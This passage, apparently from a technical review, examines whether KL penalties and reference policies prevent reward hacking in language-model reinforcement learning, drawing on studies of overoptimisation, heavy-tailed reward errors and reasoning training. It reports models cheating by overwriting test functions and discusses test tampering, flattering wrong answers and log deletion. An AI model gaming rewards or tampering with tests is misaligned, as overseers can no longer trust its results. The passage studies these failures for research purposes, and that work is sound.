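Ordinary noise alone doesn't make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. Gao and colleagues point out that the true reward would then keep rising as long as the proxy did. They attribute the decline in true reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward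 model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

Limited data need not cause a decline either. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the proxy for each response is its average true reward given the comparison data. If a policy is chosen using only that data, its expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward, so raising the proxy never lowers expected true reward. Scarce data would make true reward level off rather than fall. The decline comes from reward models that give unfamiliar outputs unjustifiably high scores, a fault that is more specific than imperfection and perhaps easier to correct.

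### A correlation that breaks down under optimisation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this argument into a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But a policy that maximises average speed uses its cars to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while everyone else waits.

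The earlier example of the crashing program fits the definition. The proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.72 across the reference policy's vague, correct and flattering answers. Under the policy trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.5, the correlation falls to −0.87 and the average true reward is lower than under the reference policy.

Their main theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the change in true reward:

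(change in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (change in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared divergence rises far more when a rare output becomes common. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error uncorrelated with the true reward. The second term in the brackets is the most that a policy at that divergence could gain from the error alone.

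In the crashing-program example, loosening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises the KL divergence about sevenfold but the chi-squared divergence 24-fold, from 1.2 to 28. At β = 1 the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.076, and the actual improvement is 0.082. At β = 0.5 it guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.59, and the actual loss is 0.53.

To use the theorem, a developer has to know ρ, which is hard to measure when some outputs are rare. The flattering answer makes up 1% of the reference's outputs, so a developer who checks 100 of them has a 37% chance of never seeing it. In that case the measured correlation would be perfect, because the vague and correct answers have accurate scores, and the theorem would give a penalty of zero. But strong optimisation can make an error common even if it was too rare to show up in the sample.

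Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the theorem's guaranteed minimum improvement is never above zero. In those cases, a developer who follows the theorem is safe from reward hacking but has no assurance that training will improve anything.

### How chi-squared and KL penalties compared

The theorem suggests two changes to standard practice: replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, and comparing the situations a policy gets into (its *occupancy*) as well as the actions it chooses in each. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy's actions stayed close to the reference, with slightly less insulin at each step, but over time the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

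Laidlaw and colleagues tested both changes in five settings. The table shows each method's median true reward at its best penalty strength (higher is better). For occupancy, it shows the better of two variants.

| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
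| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference, usually by a wide margin. Switching from KL to chi-squared while still comparing actions helped slightly with traffic and the language model and hurt slightly in the other three settings. Comparing occupancy helped in all four settings where it differs from comparing actions. With occupancy, chi-squared was clearly better in the gridworld, slightly better for traffic and glucose control, and worse for pandemic policy. The experiments therefore support the change to occupancy more strongly than the change to chi-squared.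 The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strengths, which a developer normally cannot do.

These results also show that restraint can limit improvement. Policies trained directly on the true reward scored −0.93 for traffic, −43.4 for glucose control and −2.65 for pandemic policy. The best restrained policies achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the reference in the first two settings, but only about 21% in the third.

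For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on it, because they found that a policy could hack that reward too if optimised enough.

### "Never" and "not yet"

Experiments can test only the reward models that exist, so the claim that reward models will *never* be accurate enough needs an argument in principle. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that understands its environment and chooses the policy that maximises a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. They give conditions under which almost any such proxy leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe, meaning a true reward well below what an agent that knew nothing would achieve. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about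 what they want.

In one illustration, an untrained robot that acts at random falls over and does no harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world to suit that function, so the danger comes from competence. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, which is close to what defenders of conservative optimisation hope for.

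The argument depends on the proxy reward staying fixed, scoring only outcomes, and being maximised exactly. Developers can revise a reward during training or score the model's actions directly, and real training stops well short of an exact maximum. The argument gives good reason to think no fixed reward can withstand unlimited optimisation, but it does not show that every learned reward fails before training reaches superhuman ability.

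The overoptimisation laws also fail to show that reward models will never be accurate enough. The fitted β shrinks as reward models grow, and the formulas allow it to shrink further. If its logarithmic decline continued indefinitely, β would reach zero at some finite size and overoptimisation would disappear. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but the measured trend points against the claim.

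The evidence much better supports the weaker claim that reward models are not yet accurate enough to optimise without restraint, and that scale alone is unlikely to make them so. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 still appears in experiments from 2026. Extra comparisons help only a little, and higher accuracy on a fixed test set does not reliably make a reward model safer to optimise. Making a reward model larger also only helps it match the labels it learns from. In most of these experiments the labels come from the gold reward, so a model that matched them perfectly would be a perfect reward, but a model that perfectly matched human labels would reproduce the labellers' mistakes, such as the apparent preference for copied sentences in the summarisation work of Ziegler and colleagues.

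How accurate a reward model has to be depends on how far a more capable policy has to move from its starting point, so neither claim settles it. If gold reward peaks at 100 nats when a policy is optimised against the model, the model is accurate enough for a task that needs 12 nats but not for one that needs 500.

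## How far a more capable model must move from its reference

The minimum-KL formula uses the reference's success rate on a task to calculate the minimum distance a policy must move to do better. In practice, training may move the policy much further than that, and a penalty may reduce performance even when the distance is short. Experiments on reasoning models, which developers train against verifiers in mathematics and code, give evidence on both points.

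### What the penalty costs in reasoning training

The most direct comparison is in *CARE-RFT*. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on MATH, a set of competition problems. They compared training with no penalty, with an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.04, and with their own capped version of the penalty. The table gives the results for GRPO. A MATH problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, and calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

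| Model | Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None (base model) | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| 3B | No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| 3B | KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| 3B | Capped penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |
| 7B | None (base model) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 0.089 |
| 7B | No penalty | 72.4% | 41.2% | 0.145 |
| 7B | KL penalty | 60.2% | 57.6% | 0.095 |
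| 7B | Capped penalty | 69.9% | 55.7% | 0.086 |

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other training algorithms. Across all six cases, training with the ordinary penalty achieved 46% to 64% of the MATH gain seen without it. Training with the capped penalty achieved 89% to 97%, and TruthfulQA scores stayed within about three points of the base model's.

These results support the critics' claim that the penalty reduces performance, but not their explanation. With a 0-or-1 reward, the best policy at β = 0.04 multiplies the reference's odds of success by exp(25), or about 72 billion. That policy should almost always solve a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts. GRPO rescales rewards, so this multiplier is only a guide, but it is far too large for the objective itself to explain a loss of ten points. More likely, the penalty slowed learning or limited how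 much the model's progress on training problems carried over to the test. Li and colleagues tried only one value of β, so a smaller one or a longer run might have recovered part of the loss.

They attribute the drop in factual accuracy to how the reward works. A single score for the final answer raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response, including sound steps in a wrong answer and mistaken steps in a right one. When they trained the smaller model only on its wrong answers, with no penalty, its MATH score fell by 12 points and its TruthfulQA score by 18. With the penalty, MATH fell by 1 point and TruthfulQA by 7.

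In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a later stage of training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against a verifier until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was about to decline. They then continued training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference and varying the penalty's strength, β. Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it began to fall later. With β at 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. Lambert reports a similar trade-off in training agents to use a computer terminal, where a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

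The verifier in the *ARMOR* experiments applied the same test of correctness throughout. Accuracy fell because the model learned patterns that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones. A penalty can therefore be useful even when the reward is sound, but no setting that Huang and colleagues tried gave both stability and continued improvement. Penalising the model for moving away from the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly.

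They blame the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. The penalty rises when the policy favours outputs that the reference rarely produced, but hardly rises when the policy abandons outputs that the reference often produced. Suppose the reference uses each of two sound methods half the time, and the policy comes to use one of them 99.9% of the time. The penalised KL divergence is only 0.69 nats. Averaging over the reference's outputs instead gives 2.8 nats, which grows without limit as the policy stops using the other method. In the experiments, raising β sharply reduced the first kind of divergence but reduced the second much less.

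Huang and colleagues replaced the penalty with correct answers sampled from the reference. For each problem, they added one such answer to the policy's own answers, and they based each update on a mixture of the two models. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 45.8% over 200 further steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. At least for these models, keeping the reference's good solutions worked better than penalising every departure from it.

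The two sets of experiments also show that a value of β means little on its own. A β of 0.04 halved the gains in one set, while a β of 0.1 did not prevent a collapse in the other. The two sets used different models, references and lengths of training.

### Staying close without a penalty

Good performance on a new task does not always require much movement from the reference. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. The comparison covered mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, as well as a simulated robot task. Both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially.

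The source of the training examples explains this. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers from another source, which may be far from anything it would have produced. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing four training methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own answers moved it less far from its reference for the same accuracy, whether or not they also trained on wrong answers.

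They also found that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. The relationship was strongest in a toy experiment that trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting there (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for language models. Both figures use the KL divergence averaged over the starting model's outputs, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's outputs. In the toy experiment, the usual direction explained almost as much of the variation, 93%.

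This supports conservative training, because moving less protects existing abilities and training on the model's own outputs already tends to move it less. But the second point also weakens the case for adding a penalty, and neither point reduces the minimum distance to a perfect policy, which is greater for harder tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for 0-or-1 rewards and under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model, which is the one obtained by sampling the starting model and keeping only the successes. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, that policy is log(1/p) nats away. The distance is 2.3 nats if the model succeeds one time in ten and 13.8 nats if it succeeds one time in a million.

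In practice, training does not find the perfect solution closest to the reference. Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate that solution in the toy experiment, and a network trained directly on it forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

The *CARE-RFT* results also show that training without a penalty does not always preserve older abilities. Both teams trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with GRPO, yet Li and colleagues saw TruthfulQA scores fall by 14 points. They started from a base model, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned one and averaged forgetting over six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. An average can hide a large fall on a single benchmark. Shenfeld and colleagues also say it is unknown whether their relationship holds for frontier-scale models.

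### New abilities or likelier old ones

How far reasoning training has to move a model depends on whether it teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model however many attempts both get.

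Trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and with several families of models. With 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

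Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They saw the same pattern in coding, where an answer must pass every unit test. Their claim that trained models use only reasoning already typical of the base model has weaker support, and rests partly on a comparison of probabilities for answers to just two competition problems.

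If they are right, the model needs to move only a little from its reference. For a problem that the base model solves once in 1,024 attempts, a 90% success rate requires a KL divergence of at least 5.9 nats, and even a β of about 0.11 would allow it. Penalised training could then achieve everything that this kind of reinforcement learning can. But reinforcement learning would not produce abilities far beyond the base model's, with or without a penalty.

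*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model's reasoning can go beyond that of its base model if the developer chooses the order of the training problems, often from easier to harder. This is plausible in principle, because practice on easier, related problems might raise the success rate on a hard one from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Ordinary sampling would then find successes to reinforce.

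Raising a model's success rate from one in a trillion to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 24.5 nats from the reference, whatever the order of the problems. A KL penalty with β of about 0.034 would allow this, so typical penalties in reasoning training do not rule it out. The larger concern is that a penalty allowing this much movement could also let equally rare harmful outputs become routine.

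The evidence does not yet settle which side is right, partly because the line between new and existing abilities is blurred. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Matrenok and colleagues say that success over many attempts cannot prove that a model has found reasoning outside its base model's distribution. They think most of the gains so far come from raising the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. The useful quantity is how rare the solution was before training, because this rarity also determines the minimum KL divergence.

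Huang and colleagues offer some evidence of broader ability. When they extended training with their method, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 60.5% to 62.3% on one model and from 70.6% to 72.2% on another. But these gains are over earlier trained checkpoints, not the base models, and 16 attempts is too few to rule out the reversal that Yue and colleagues found.

Whether a model loses problems its reference could solve is separate from how far it moves. With a 0-or-1 reward, the penalised optimum raises the chance of success on every problem that the reference sometimes solves. If trained models lose such problems, they have moved in ways that greater accuracy does not require. A small penalty did not prevent this when Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001. Single-attempt accuracy was similar to that of training without the penalty, but success within 128 attempts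 was much lower.

### Replacing the reference during training

Resetting the reference lets training continue when the old one has become an obstacle. NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They kept a penalty for diverging from the reference, with β at only 0.0001, because it stabilised training and helped preserve variety in the model's outputs. They argue that other teams' reasons for dropping the penalty apply mostly to base models, whereas their starting model could already produce coherent reasoning.

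As training continued, the KL term could dominate the loss, leaving the policy with ever smaller updates. This is surprising at such a small β, since 100 nats of divergence would subtract only 0.01 from the reward. NVIDIA's formula for estimating KL divergence may be one cause, because it can produce very large values when the policy samples a token to which it gives a much lower probability than the reference does.

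The researchers reset the reference and cleared the optimiser's stored state when validation scores fell or stopped improving, or when KL divergence suddenly rose. The first of eight successive runs ended with unstable training and falling scores. After a reset, the second run continued with the same settings and scores rose again. Later runs added instruction-following data, sampled more answers per problem, and allowed longer responses.

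By the end, average scores had risen by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in coding, 25 in science and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong format and so scored poorly even on simple arithmetic. On some harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which NVIDIA attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. These failures suggest that long training with resets did not supply every ability the starting model lacked.

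It is also unclear how much of the run's improvement came from changing the reference, because the researchers reset the optimiser at the same moment and changed other settings along the way. In a cleaner comparison, Huang and colleagues found that, with their method, replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher accuracy than keeping it fixed. Their reference supplied sample answers and was used in the update rule, so the result does not directly measure the effect of resetting the reference in a KL penalty, but it supports the idea that an old reference can hold training back.

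It is not unusual to update the reference during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) also penalises divergence from an updated reference, and describes this as standard practice for policy-gradient methods.

### Whether resets are still conservative

Resetting the reference lets the policy move further, but it removes the limit on the policy's total movement. Suppose each stage trains to its optimum under the same reward and the same β. The first stage multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β), before rescaling, and the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After n stages, the policy is the same as the optimum of a single run with a penalty coefficient of β/n, so four stages at β = 0.2 give the same policy as one at β = 0.05.

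Training in stages solves the problem critics raise about rare successes. At a β of about 0.23, each stage multiplies the odds of success by 81. If the original reference completes a task once in a million attempts, the success rate rises to 0.008% after one stage, 0.65% after two, 35% after three and 98% after four. This works only if training can find the early successes, which would take an enormous amount of sampling.

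The same process amplifies errors in the reward. In the example of the crashing program, the flattering but wrong answer starts at 1% and reaches 11% after one stage at β = 1. A reset and another stage at β = 1 raise it to 54%, and a third stage raises it to 91%. The average true reward rises from 0.38 to 0.46, then falls to −0.15 and −0.82. Although the penalty has the same strength in every stage, after the first stage it no longer prevents the wrong answer from dominating.

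A developer who measures only the divergence from the current reference would also underestimate the change. The first stage moves the policy 0.27 nats from the original reference, and the second moves it 0.60 nats from the new one. These sum to 0.87 nats, but the final policy's KL divergence from the original reference is 1.97 nats. KL divergences from successive references don't add up to the total divergence, so developers need to keep the original model and measure against it directly.

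Caps on the density ratio compound too. If each stage allows an output to become at most ten times as likely as it was under that stage's reference, six stages allow it to become a million times as likely as it was at the start. An act of test tampering that started with a probability of one in a billion could reach one in a thousand without any stage exceeding its cap.

The guarantee can start afresh only if developers check the new reference before they trust it. If they establish that it tampers with tests at most once in ten million attempts, a further stage with a cap of ten keeps the rate at or below one in a million, whatever happened in earlier stages. When N independent samples contain no tampering, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/N, so establishing this by sampling alone would take around 30 million samples without tampering. Developers would also need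 a way to recognise tampering without relying on the reward used in training.

Neither reasoning project set out to check this. NVIDIA's validation set covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following and a logic puzzle, all of which measure capability. Through monitoring, the researchers found one fault when responses suddenly became longer because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop. They added a penalty for responses that did not end properly. A fault that affected neither test scores nor response length could have passed unnoticed into the next reference.

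Huang and colleagues show that the choice of reference matters even for capability. They started their method from the best checkpoint, at step 140, and from one at step 200, after accuracy had dropped. Training improved both, but the run from the better checkpoint reached markedly higher accuracy. Resetting the reference on a fixed schedule, regardless of the current policy's quality, risks making a temporarily worse policy the new starting point.

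### Starting from a stronger model

Defenders of restraint can also reply that better pretraining produces a stronger reference, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to move the model as far. Under the formula that Matrenok and colleagues derive, a β of about 0.23 raises a 10% success rate to 90% and a 55% success rate to 99%.

A fixed penalty therefore need not become more restrictive as capability grows. If each new generation of pretraining raises success on the next set of difficult tasks to about 10%, reinforcement learning with the same β can raise it to 90% every time. The penalty becomes more restrictive only if reinforcement learning has to supply a larger share of the improvement. Critics usually assume a fixed reference and ever harder tasks, which weakens their argument.

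The findings of Yue and colleagues fit this reply, because the base models they tested could already solve most of the problems that training made reliable. They also found that the starting model can be strengthened by *distillation*, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA also suggested more fine-tuning data to give its model a better start on the puzzles it could not learn.

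The reply is less convincing for tasks that no person can do. Human writing contains few successful examples of them, so stronger demonstrations may have to come from other AI systems, which may have acquired their abilities through reinforcement learning. Distillation can pass on the effects of that training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student network on the outputs of a teacher that had learned by reinforcement learning, and the student matched the teacher's balance between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. A student could presumably also inherit behaviour that exploits a flawed reward.

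A small measured divergence may leave out most of the movement that matters. NVIDIA's starting model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. The penalty measured divergence from that starting model at first and, after each reset, from a later copy of the policy. It therefore never limited behaviour that the starting model had inherited from DeepSeek-R1.

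## Whether staying close to the reference prevents reward hacking

Whether staying close to the reference protects against reward hacking depends on how far a policy has to move from the reference before it can hack the reward, and on how the reference itself behaves. Critics and defenders of conservative methods both assume that staying close does protect against it.

### How little movement a hack needs

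The minimum-KL formula applies to cheating just as it does to honest success. In *Steering RL Training*, a coding experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of outputs that cheated by overwriting the test function rose from 0.09% to 79%. The least KL divergence that allows such a rise is

0.79 · log(0.79/0.0009) + 0.21 · log(0.21/0.9991) ≈ 5.0 nats

The 0.09% also includes outputs that overwrote the function without needing to or without success. Counting similar outputs after training gives 93%, and an increase that large requires a KL divergence of at least 6.3 nats.

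Five nats is a modest distance from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats for texts of about 24 tokens, and raising the probability of an honest success from one in a thousand to 90% takes 5.9 nats. A KL penalty of ordinary strength would not prevent the hack either. If the hack earns 1 and every other answer to a hard problem earns 0, the policy that maximises the penalised reward hacks at least 79% of the time whenever the penalty coefficient β is below about 0.12.

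These figures describe a policy that changes only how often it hacks. Real training also changes wording, length and format, so a policy that hacks may have moved much further from the reference. Gao and colleagues point out that a well-targeted change can transform a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget, while changes unrelated to the reward can add KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. The KL divergence that a developer measures during training is therefore weak evidence for or against hacking.

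### A penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but made no measurable difference to the gold reward. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, which a developer could also have achieved by stopping an unpenalised run early.

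Staying close to the reference did help in this experiment, since a policy that stopped before the peak avoided overoptimisation, but a developer would still have had to know where the peak was. The penalty gave no further benefit, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for rewards from a language-model judge, with much the same hacking at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1.

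The path a policy takes during training can also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested the prediction that training with reference resets matches a single stage of training with a proportionally weaker penalty. The proxy reward was roughly as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes the difference to the training path, because both procedures have the same optimum. If the finding holds elsewhere, resets do less harm than one would calculate from the optimum alone.

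### Rare outputs with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It shows that whether a KL penalty can make up for this error depends on how often the reference produces outputs with extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as a normal distribution is.

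Suppose the proxy reward's error is heavy-tailed, exceeding t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them in 1% of outputs, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million, once in 100,000 outputs is enough to gain at least 10, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would take a KL divergence of 50 nats.

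Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence hardly changes its average, so the policy is hardly better than the reference despite its high proxy reward. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

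The second policy in the example matches the reference in 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs, so a developer who read a sample of them would probably see nothing wrong. However, the extreme outputs would have to be sampled during training before they could be reinforced, and a score above a million would stand out in the training logs. A cap on the density ratio would also stop this policy, which makes the extreme outputs ten trillion times more likely than the reference does. Even a loose cap of a million would limit them to one in a trillion outputs.

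A density cap fails to prevent reward hacking at some settings. Kwa and colleagues also studied a policy that samples only reference outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold far enough brings the average true reward back to that of the reference, because almost all the selected outputs then have extreme errors.

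The penalty is enough to prevent reward hacking when the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Suppose the proxy reward r is the sum of the true reward and the error. The optimal penalised policy weights the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), which splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Because the two are independent, the error factor does not change the distribution of the true reward. The policy therefore achieves as much true reward as it would with a perfect proxy, although it moves further from the reference to do so. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, if the true reward has no upper bound.

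This result gives little support for strong restraint, because under its assumptions weakening the penalty always increases true reward. The assumptions also probably fail in practice. If errors were independent and light-tailed, lowering β would never reduce the best penalised policy's true reward, but in overoptimisation experiments the gold reward rises and then falls. Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of the true reward, and say that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

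### Evidence from open reward models

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on the random strings and Starling's on the generated texts looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous, but random strings poorly represent what a language model writes.

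Sampling rarely produces the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling scores. The best sequence scored about 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3 for ordinary outputs, and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Selecting high-scoring outputs from ordinary samples gains far more reward at the same KL divergence.

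These reward models therefore seem safe from catastrophic Goodhart, but the evidence covers only two models from 2024 or earlier and a search that could reach only a tiny part of the possible sequences. It also concerns the proxy reward as a whole, not the error separately. Light-tailed scores make a heavy-tailed error unlikely, but they don't show that the error is independent of the true reward, which the favourable theorem also requires.

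Developers can rule out this failure by bounding the reward. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 is already bounded, so heavy tails cannot explain hacking in reasoning training that uses only such a reward. Bounding is less attractive when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is profit, which is heavy-tailed. If a developer clips that reward, a ruinous loss gets the same reward as a large one.

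Even with heavy tails, training might not find these policies, because many other kinds of policy also have a high penalised reward. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it hacks, and how extreme its hacks are. Once the hacks are extreme enough, lowering answer quality to stay within the cap reduces the proxy reward much less than hacking less often would.

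### What an imitator cannot rule out

The reference can cause problems even when the reward distribution is well behaved. Developers would like a policy to stay close to how people they trust would act, but they cannot compute the probability that a person would take a given action, so they use a model that imitates people as the reference. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people.

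Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator reduces KL(people ‖ imitator), which becomes large when the imitator gives too little probability to things people do, but stays small when it gives a little probability to things they never do. Suppose the trusted people never delete a log file, and the imitator differs from them only in deleting one 1% of the time. This divergence is then only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

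The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis about its demonstrators that can be written as a computer program. It weights each hypothesis by its fit to the data and its simplicity, halving the initial weight for every extra bit of program length. The proof converts any hypothesis about the demonstrators into a second one, in which they behave exactly as the first predicts until some event that has never yet occurred, and from then on act to obtain a very high reward.

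The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the event occurs, so no earlier data can favour either. The second has less weight only because its program is longer, with extra code to describe the event, the reward and a search for actions that earn it. If that code took 20 bits, the second hypothesis would have about a millionth of the first one's weight. Every hypothesis has a counterpart like this, so after the event the imitator must assign a probability of at least about one in a million to reward-seeking behaviour that its demonstrators would never show. An optimiser could then switch to that behaviour while adding at most about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator.

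The policy incurs this KL divergence only once, when it switches. The imitator's own predictions then adapt to the new pattern, so continuing with it adds little or no divergence. Honest work on long tasks keeps adding divergence, so longer tasks call for larger total budgets. A budget of 94.5 nats, the minimum for the earlier 1,000-step task, would leave ample room for a switch that uses 14. This is a serious problem for conservative training of agents, because a simple bad policy needs no more divergence on a long task than on a short one.

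More training data helps very little, because it affects the bound only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

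The theorem's practical importance depends on the length of the extra code. Twenty bits is an illustration, and a program that searches for high-reward actions would surely take more. At 300 bits the bound would be about 208 nats, well above the budgets in most of the experiments described so far. The theorem also assumes an imitator that no computer could run exactly, and actual language models may give simple but unfamiliar behaviour more or less probability than the ideal imitator would. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested whether part of the argument holds for a real model.

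### A teacher that learns to stay silent

Their experiment used conversations between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference for the teacher's policy. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive its sentiment was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The researchers designed the teacher's network to enforce a KL budget over each 256-token episode, and trained policies with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

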